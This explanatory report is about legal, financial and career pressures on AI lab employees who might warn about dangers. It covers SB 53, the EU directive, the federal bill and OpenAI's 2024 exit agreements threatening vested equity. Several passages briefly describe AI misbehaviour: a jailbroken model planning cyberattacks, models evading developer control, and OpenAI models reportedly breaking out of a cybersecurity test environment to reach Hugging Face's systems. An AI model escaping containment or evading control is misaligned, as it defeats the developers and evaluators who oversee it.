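# Financial, career and immigration pressures that discourage AI lab employees from warning

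## What counts as a warning, and what protects the person who gives it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their staff test new models before release, so they know what the tests found and how well the safeguards work. Outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to publish. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks.

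In this report, warning means telling someone with the power to act, inside or outside the company, about a danger or wrongdoing at an AI company. Some warnings are protected disclosures, which means the law forbids the employer to punish the employee for giving that kind of warning to that recipient. Many other warnings have no such protection. Lawyers call the punishment retaliation, and it can include dismissal or the loss of pay, projects or reputation.

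The distinction matters in the United States because most jobs there are "at will", meaning either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute (such as an anti-retaliation law), a contract or a court-made rule forbids the reason. If no exception applies, a researcher dismissed for warning about a model probably has no legal claim.

The issue became public in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and said it would not enforce the promises. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements (promises not to reveal a company's non-public information). They also complained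 that ordinary whistleblower law deals with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

### Four ways of warning

The mildest way to warn is to raise a concern internally, with a manager, the legal department, the board or an anonymous reporting line. The people who hear it can change the product, and confidential information stays inside the company. US law protects some of these conversations. An employee in California who tells a superior that the company is breaking the law is protected, but one who argues in a meeting that a model needs another month of testing probably isn't, unless the danger is grave enough to fall under the newer rules described below.

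Whistleblower statutes exist mainly to protect people who report to a government body. Even these reports are protected only if the statute covers their subject and, often, the agency that receives them.

Employees have far less legal protection when they speak to the press or the public. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it does not stop a private employer from firing someone over an interview. The AI-specific American rules do not protect disclosures to journalists, and Bullock and Arnold expect that even the federal bill now before Congress would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

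The last option is to resign and say why. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had left, partly because the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) linked his statement to the alarm that surrounded Senate negotiations the following week, so this kind of warning can reach powerful people very quickly. Anti-retaliation law gives less protection to people who have resigned, because they no longer have a job to protect. Contracts are the main restriction on what they can say. These include the confidentiality agreement and sometimes a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts.

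### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower law covers reports of legal violations. The summary of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that the state's existing rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a breach of law. The well-known federal statutes are narrower because they deal with finance. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the fraud at Enron, and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. A lab that builds a hazardous model and describes it honestly to its investors has not defrauded them, and an employee who went to the securities regulator would have to present a safety problem as a misleading statement to shareholders.

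AI fits this pattern badly because there are so few laws about it. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal test shows that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting designed to get around safeguards), the model will plan and execute cyberattacks, which the evaluators think could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to circumvent, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then reports the results confidentially to an appropriate government agency. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain that the company had broken the law as it stood in mid-2025, and therefore doubtful that the employee would have any recourse if the company fired her.

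In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who noticed the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body. They find it unclear whether current law would protect her.

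Some statutes protect warnings about danger even when no law has been broken. Federal civil servants have had protection for decades when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railway workers have it when they report hazardous conditions. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states, which otherwise protect only reports of illegality. States have a reason to be cautious about covering danger, since an employee can usually point to the law a company has broken, but colleagues may honestly disagree about what is dangerous. Bullock and Arnold also concede that too broad a rule could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

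### California's SB 53

California, home to several leading labs, addressed part of the gap with SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

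The statute gives the new protection only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator who tests a model for weapons knowledge qualifies, but an engineer who speeds up training or a product manager who overhears that a test went badly probably does not.

The act also covers only a narrow set of dangers. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with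 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or to what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. An employee warning that a chatbot worsens the delusions of one user after another, a harm that has worried many people, would have difficulty meeting this test.

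A covered employee may take such a report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the press and, oddly, the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though the same act requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public.

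There is a second route, which I suspect will matter more in practice than the catastrophic one.

The act also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. In Bullock and Arnold's invented case, damage in the tens of millions of dollars would fall well short of $1 billion, so a report of the danger alone might not be protected. A report of the false account of the test results might be, if the tests were part of the company's published framework. In that case, the employee would be safer reporting the false account than the danger. Staff who are not "covered" can also use this route, because SB 53 preserves their right under section 1102.5 to report violations of the act.

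Once an employee shows that her warning contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court may award her lawyers' fees, and it must weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues when it considers a temporary order. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Every quarter they must share the reports with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that office has reviewed.

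### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has extended the directive to breaches of that act. The directive protects a much wider range of people than California does, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders. They may report internally or go straight to a competent authority.

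The directive still requires a breach, but defines that to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a lab that ignored a serious danger might well be in breach. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some public statements. A person may go public if she has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time allowed, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. However, these protections operate through the national laws of the member states, and it is doubtful how much they would help a researcher fired in San Francisco.

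### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. Its main advance over existing law would be to protect reports of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would also protect reports of federal law-breaking and of security weaknesses that could let foreign states or others steal AI technology. Bullock and Arnold think it would probably still not cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

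The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors, according to Legisletter's summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

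The bill has not become law. Legisletter's page, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day it was introduced. That same month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November, and negotiations over the defence bill continued that month. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

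Other federal drafts could take protection away from Californians. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would for three years displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would keep state laws of general applicability (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Section 1102.5 is a general law and would presumably survive. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 is more at risk because it applies only to AI developers and because SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. A lawyer could respond that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, so Californian staff might exchange SB 53's protections for federal ones.

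Separate Senate negotiations included a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, but the talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The direction in Congress may have changed since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to preempt only state AI laws less stringent than the bill itself. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and SB 53 remains in force for now.

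### What company policies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires. On 12 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which covers concerns about AI safety as well as law and company rules, and expressly prohibits retaliation. Staff who don't want to approach a manager can use an anonymous "Integrity Line", which has been open at all hours since April 2024. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reports go to the board's audit committee.

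The policy also confirms that staff may report to government agencies, and OpenAI's announcement gives four examples: the federal bodies for labour relations, employment discrimination and securities, and the California Attorney General. Only the Attorney General has a specific role under SB 53. The announcement adds that current and former employees still may not disclose trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". That exception matters because a useful warning about a model will often contain test results or details of its training. Whether an employee may pass these on depends on the same statutes, with the same gaps. Inside the company, the promise of no retaliation also depends on departments that answer to the management an employee may be complaining about.

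### How the labs pay their staff

Frontier labs pay technical staff a salary plus equity, which is either shares or units that behave much like shares. The company grants the equity at the start, but the employee earns it over time through vesting. At American technology companies, vesting commonly takes four years, with a "cliff" at the end of the first year. An employee who leaves before the cliff keeps none of the equity.

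Suppose an employee's grant is worth $2 million when she is hired. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets none of it. If she leaves after two years, half has vested and she gives up the other half, which is worth $1 million at the original value or $3 million if the company's value has tripled. These sums are realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

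Employees of Google or Meta can sell vested shares on a stock exchange, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, whose shares have no public market. Their staff have depended mostly on tender offers, which are arranged sales in which holders may sell to approved buyers on terms the company largely sets. An employee can therefore be rich on paper for years while the company influences when, and whether, she can sell her shares.

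A safety researcher in San Francisco who believes a model could cause a catastrophe might say nothing, even though she can now take her evidence to the Attorney General and the law forbids her employer from punishing her for it.

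## Three explanations of why lab employees stay silent

People who follow the AI labs offer three main explanations for why employees stay silent. One is that they would lose too much by speaking, whatever the law provides. Another is that they have more power than almost any other employees, and stay quiet because they broadly agree with the company or think they can do more good from inside. Lawyers often add that employees can't work out what they are allowed to say. Most participants in the debate accept some of each, but what would help depends on which explanation matters most. A clearer statute won't do much for someone who fears for her career, and neither a statute nor money will lead someone to criticize a company she thinks is behaving well.

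### Speaking costs too much

Many people who hold this view have worked at a lab. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter, says that some of its signatories "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

Lost income is the most obvious cost. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will and that anyone it dismisses could lose lucrative future payouts. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* argues that "monster salaries" give employees more to lose by speaking out. A retaliation claim might recover some of the money, but only after months or years.

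Advocates for whistleblowers also argue that most retaliation would never reach a court. One lab insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". An employee who is left off the next big project because of something she said would find retaliation much harder to prove than one who is dismissed, since a dismissal has a date and a paper trail. AIWI also describes cases from other industries in which a report goes straight to the managers involved in the misconduct, who intimidate the employee until she gives up on using her rights. European law already requires companies to run internal channels, and AIWI says that retaliation happens there anyway.

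Anonymity is hard to keep. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that someone agonising over a leak rereads the document. He adds that people also give themselves away by complaining internally and then going outside when nobody listens. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to fix the problem inside their organisation. Taking this responsible first step therefore makes an employee easier to identify if she later goes outside.

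This explanation's weakness is that it fits any silence, including that of people with nothing to report. Much of the evidence also comes from insiders who were willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity and are presumably more worried than their colleagues.

### Researchers have power and mostly choose not to use it

Alexander himself thinks lab staff are in a strong position. In November 2026 he argued that they should organise, and responded to the worry that companies would simply fire them. He said good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are "nearly irreplaceable", so a company would hesitate to fire dozens of them at once, and trying to would be a public-relations disaster. He argued that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it to. He therefore concluded that legal protection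 against dismissal is not their main safeguard.

Other writers agree that the companies need their staff's goodwill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the labs are scared that employees will decide the companies are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. Staff have got their way before. Google let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse in 2019 after widespread employee opposition, as the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

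If researchers are this powerful, fear can't explain most of their silence. Many may instead agree with what their company is doing. Others may be worried but think they are more useful inside, because anyone who replaced them would care less about safety. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes both people who go to work because they are convinced that AI will save us and people who would rather do anything else but believe that AI will kill us without them. Fortune (2026) describes a similar theory, that no rival will act as responsibly as one's own lab. An employee who believes this might think a public warning could make the world more dangerous by weakening her employer.

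The companies say they welcome dissent. In October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who dispute its reasons, a research leader there told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). xAI's safety framework promises that employees may report non-compliance anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 75% for its speak-up culture but noted that it was light on details. Such promises are weak evidence of how a company treats employees who rely on them.

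A bigger problem is that Alexander's argument is about groups, while most warnings start with one person. He calls whistleblowing "a fraught process" and thinks a person acting alone will probably fail to cover her tracks. Even a company that couldn't do without thirty of its researchers can usually do without one.

Even employees who act together often fail to change their company's decisions. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026 nearly 1,000 Google staff and over 100 OpenAI staff signed a letter against the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google signed a classified deal anyway. Lovely, who reports these cases, also writes that DeepMind's founders grew worried in 2017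 about Google's plans for their technology and tried to break away. They had enough bargaining power to get higher salaries and stock awards for themselves and their staff, and they stayed.

High pay can also keep people quiet even when nobody threatens to take it away. A Meta employee in London said that until recently most colleagues saw high pay with a chance of layoff as a "fair deal" (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). They began to organise only when the company added invasive monitoring. Their earlier acceptance sounds more like choice than fear, although the employee asked for anonymity because of possible reprisals.

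### Employees can't tell what the law allows

Bullock and Arnold put most weight on legal uncertainty. They make their fullest case in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed SB 53. They start from the premise that many people with valuable information will stay quiet by default, and that anything that reduces uncertainty and friction will probably bring more of them forward.

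They describe several kinds of legal uncertainty. Where no statute applies, judges in most states will at least forbid a dismissal that violates a clearly established public policy. But the result depends so much on how a particular court reads the facts that even an employee with a lawyer often can't predict it. Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee can't count on this, so an agreement that would fail in court may still keep her quiet.

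Employees can also be sued or even prosecuted for wrongfully disclosing trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover a researcher whose evidence shows that a model is dangerous but not that anyone has broken the law. Even if she knows that SB 53 forbids her employer to punish her, she might not know whether she can safely hand over the test results.

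Even specialists disagree about which states protect employees who report dangers to the public. Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute that protects any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state with such a rule. An engineer who looks up the law online is unlikely to understand it better than these specialists do.

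Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that vague law discourages people from coming forward, according to UntoldMag. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) described staff as relying on patchy state laws. Contracts add to the confusion. In July 2024, Transformer reports, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements appeared to make staff seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures, so employees had to decide whose interpretation to trust.

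Bullock and Arnold propose a statute that would cover serious dangers, name an office to receive reports and override conflicting contracts. They think even employees whom existing law already protects could become more willing to report, because some would first learn of their rights from news coverage of the new statute.

This kind of uncertainty is hard to separate from fear. Another insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". An email to the legal department could answer the question, but it would also attract attention. A clear public statute helps because an employee can read it without asking anyone at work. It helps less if the employee doubts that a report would lead to anything. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that an agency with the power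 to act is as important as the protections.

California's SB 53, which has given a defined group of staff clearer protection since January 2026, offers a rough test of whether uncertainty was the main obstacle. If it was, reports from that group should rise, and faster than reports from colleagues outside it. The Attorney General's annual publications, due from January 2027, may give a first indication. However, they will omit most purely internal reports, and the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 would probably have increased reporting under any law.

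### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations lead to different expectations on four questions of fact.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about how pay that still depends on good relations with the company affects who speaks out. If fear of losing money explains most silence, warnings should come mainly from people whose money is safe or already gone, such as former staff, employees of listed companies and those who have sold their shares. If researchers are powerful and mostly content, the size of an unvested grant should make little difference. If legal uncertainty is the obstacle, the contract's wording should matter more than the sum at stake, and a binding promise never to touch vested equity should free people to speak even with millions outstanding.

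Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He gave up the money before he spoke, which fits the view that financial cost keeps employees silent, but the prospect of it did not keep him at Anthropic for two more months, which gives a reason to doubt that view. His remark also suggests that shares give their owner a reason to keep quiet even if the company can never take them back, because a warning may lower their value. A law against retaliation would not remove that reason. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a rise in a company's market value as a possible "collective reward" that encourages staff to censor themselves.

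**Do other employers punish people who warn?** Employees fear blacklisting, where other employers refuse to hire them because they gave a warning. If the cost explanation is right, people who warn should struggle to find comparable work. If talent is as scarce as Alexander says, rivals should compete to hire them. If legal uncertainty is the explanation, the pattern should be more mixed, with employers accepting critics but avoiding anyone who may have disclosed confidential material, because the line between criticism and disclosure is unclear.

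Jan Leike is the best-known counterexample to the claim that labs blacklist critics. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*), and he soon took a safety research job at Anthropic (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*). But he was a famous researcher who had resigned, and he moved to a competitor that presents itself as the safer lab. His experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior engineer fired for leaking.

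**Do visa holders behave differently?** Some employees' right to stay in the country depends on a job with a sponsoring company. If employees stay silent mainly because of what they could lose, visa holders should warn less often than colleagues of the same seniority and wealth, and the gap should close once they get permanent residence. If researchers are scarce enough, the gap should be small, because another lab would quickly sponsor them. Legal uncertainty would also produce a gap, because visa holders have immigration rules to worry about too, but good legal advice should narrow it. Counting named warnings isn't enough to test this, because the people with the most to lose are the most likely to sign anonymously or not at all.

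If fear keeps staff quiet, anonymous surveys should find far more alarm than staff express under their own names, and many people should speak up once enough colleagues have. The former Uber executive Mark MacGann waited many months for others to step forward before he disclosed his evidence, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. If staff are silent because they agree with their lab, their private and public opinions should be much the same. Staff who stay to influence the company are harder to classify because they do share the concerns, but there should be a record of their objections inside the company. If the law is the obstacle, we would expect worried employees to say they don't know what they may disclose, and those who have had legal advice to speak up more.

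Recent events fit more than one of these explanations. In July 2026, over a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, which suggests that many employees will speak up when they can do so together. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and kept his job. But saying that AI in general could be catastrophic, as several lab leaders have, is much safer than saying that one's own employer hid a test result.

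Some silence may not fit any of the three explanations. A DeepMind researcher wrote to Lovely in late 2023 that colleagues "don't talk about long-term risk… in the office", because Google thought of safety mainly as a matter of legality and offensiveness. The researcher didn't mention threats, contentment or confusion about the law. In an office like that, an employee may have little idea how many colleagues share her worries.

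## Can a company use vested equity to keep former employees quiet?

OpenAI did so from 2019 until May 2024, using exit paperwork that made departing staff choose between equity they had already earned and the freedom to criticise the company. Most seem to have signed, although a court might have refused to let OpenAI take their equity. OpenAI maintains that it never took anyone's.

### What departing staff had to sign

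OpenAI first sent employees who resigned a letter (OpenAI, 2024) telling them that to keep any vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days. The release was a separate contract that lapsed if it wasn't signed within seven days, so in practice employees had only a week unless OpenAI chose to send a new copy.

A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. OpenAI's release included that promise, covering retaliation and whistleblowing claims, but it also required the employee not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. This non-disparagement clause had no end date and no exception for criticism that was true or based on public facts. The employee also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer,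 tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.

If she broke these promises, OpenAI could seek uncapped damages, its legal fees and the equity itself. She received nothing for signing beyond the units she had already earned. A commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that companies usually offer departing employees extra severance pay for signing such agreements.

The contract still let her give information to state and federal agencies, but she gave up any money she might recover from OpenAI through an agency's case. If an agency ordered her to speak, she had to notify OpenAI's HR department promptly. She had no similar freedom to speak to journalists or researchers at other labs.

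### Where OpenAI got the power to cancel units

OpenAI relied on the rules of the holding company that handles its equity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, signed OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) on 10 April 2023. It gave the company several ways to take back vested units:

- If a leaver did not sign a general release within 60 days, her units fell to zero. The clause mentions only legal claims, but OpenAI could insist on a release whose "form and substance" it found acceptable. That is presumably how a promise not to sue grew into a promise not to criticise.
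- If the company removed a holder for certain reasons, it could cut her units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". One reason was "Cause", a legal term for serious misconduct. Another was a good-faith finding that keeping her as a member would be materially adverse to the company's interests.
- Once someone had left, the company could buy back her units at any time for their fair market value. She would get the money but miss any later rise in the price.

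Ordinary departure was not among the reasons for cutting units to zero, but a company could easily decide that a former employee who had just published a damaging account of its safety testing was "materially adverse" to its interests. Under the clauses on releases and removal, she might also have to return some of the distributions she received.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He wrote on LessWrong that the equity he had given up was probably worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Gantt, a law student at Harvard, estimates the equity at about $1.7 million, while AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates of $1.7 million to $2 million. At the lower figure, the rest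 of the family's net worth would have been about $300,000.

Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. Even after refusing to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

He wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Another user asked how it compared with the good he could have done by keeping the money and giving it away. One reply was that a non-disparagement agreement with a major lab should probably rule a person out of leadership in AI safety, especially policy work. On that view, signing would have deprived him of much of his future influence, which might well have done more good than the donations.

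### How the agreements came out

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published in Vox on 17 May 2024, revealed the lifelong ban on criticism, the ban on acknowledging the agreement and the threat to vested equity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

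Altman responded the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", apologised for it and said he hadn't known about it.

On 22 May Vox published a second report, with the documents. Altman's signature was on the holding company's agreement. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, but he had signed the letter telling departing employees to sign or lose their units. Altman may have signed a long corporate agreement without reading every clause, but it is harder to believe that nobody senior knew about the letters, because OpenAI's own staff were using them to press people for signatures.

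One employee asked for an extra week to review the documents, but a representative insisted on the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". A third hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not sell them in future company-run share sales. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

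OpenAI backed down on 23 May, writing to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and promised to drop the clause from its standard exit paperwork. CNBC reported one exception for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Piper later wrote that this exception applied to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably to the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic.

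### Why the threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out

Altman said that OpenAI never clawed back any equity. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of whether the threat worked, because OpenAI had no reason to cancel the equity of people who signed and kept quiet.

A former employee might have $2 million in vested units and think there is only a 5% chance that OpenAI would take them if she published a critical article. Her expected loss would still be $100,000, before any damages or legal fees, and the article would probably earn her nothing. OpenAI paid nothing to keep this threat in place, yet most people would want a strong reason to publish despite it.

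The secrecy clause made the threat harder to judge, because people who had signed could not discuss the agreement with former colleagues and so could not easily learn whether others had refused and kept their units. Outsiders didn't know about the clause and could mistake the signers' silence for satisfaction with the company.

The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), co-written by Adam Scholl, estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that over 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements. At the time, only five had publicly said they were released from them. The post asked any others who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so, which would make the silence of the rest more informative. One respondent had hesitated to mention his release because OpenAI had freed him from the promise not to criticise it but not from the promise to keep the agreement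 secret, so he had to ask HR for permission.

Some signers report that the money hardly mattered to them. One, who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recalled assuming that the clause couldn't possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism, and never thinking that OpenAI might take back the equity. Signing probably had some effect, but mainly because this person wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would continue to share confidential information. The same person thought criticism was discouraged more by other pressures, such as ordinary confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to look neutral, and the labs' informal power to withdraw collaboration or make life harder for colleagues.

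Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed, thought enforcing the clause would have looked so bad for OpenAI that its main effect depended on how constrained each person felt. He suspected that some felt quite constrained and that others had never noticed the clause. His view seems to fit the evidence best. Very few people announced after 23 May that they had been released, but Piper, who had heard from many former employees, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. Hilton offered several explanations for their silence, including that most people don't want to disparage a former employer anyway.

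If the clause had been the main thing holding people back, we would expect a burst of criticism after OpenAI withdrew it. The closest thing to one was the Right to Warn letter, which came out twelve days after the memo. Its named signatories included five former OpenAI employees, but one of them, Kokotajlo, had never signed the exit agreement.

### Losing vested equity through dismissal

The exit agreement mostly affected people who had already decided to leave. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quoted a thread in which Hilton described a separate threat to current employees. He wrote that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had historically put staff at risk of losing vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality.

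This clause affects warnings more directly than the ban on disparagement does, because a useful warning often needs internal evidence. Suppose an employee sends an outside expert the results of a test that her managers have ignored. The company could treat this as a breach of confidentiality, dismiss her for cause and cancel the equity she had earned over several years. She might persuade a court or arbitrator that the law protected her disclosure, but by then she would already have lost her job and her equity.

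In May 2024, during a dispute about exit documents, OpenAI said it "never will take away vested equity". Taken literally, this appears to rule out using vested equity to keep former employees quiet, but some former staff wanted firmer assurances. One asked OpenAI whether it would ever force former employees to sell their units at fair market value, according to emails he shared with CNBC (2024). He wrote that he needed answers before he and others could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity".

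The memo also may not have changed the exit agreement, which required both sides to sign any change. The former employee at METR pointed out that this left the legal status of OpenAI's emails unclear. A judge might still hold the company to a written promise that people had relied on. Even then, an employee would keep her equity but could lose her job, and Hilton warned that staff might fear "being fired and sued for damages".

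### What the labs have promised since

Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After LessWrong users discussed them in July 2024, the co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce them in existing agreements. He added that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had signed.

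The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compares their public commitments in its AI Safety Index. According to AIWI, the January 2026 edition gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, received 7. Meta and xAI received zero because neither had publicly disclosed any such protection. These scores concern what staff may say, not whether a company can cancel vested units after a dismissal for cause, which depends on the employee's grant agreement.

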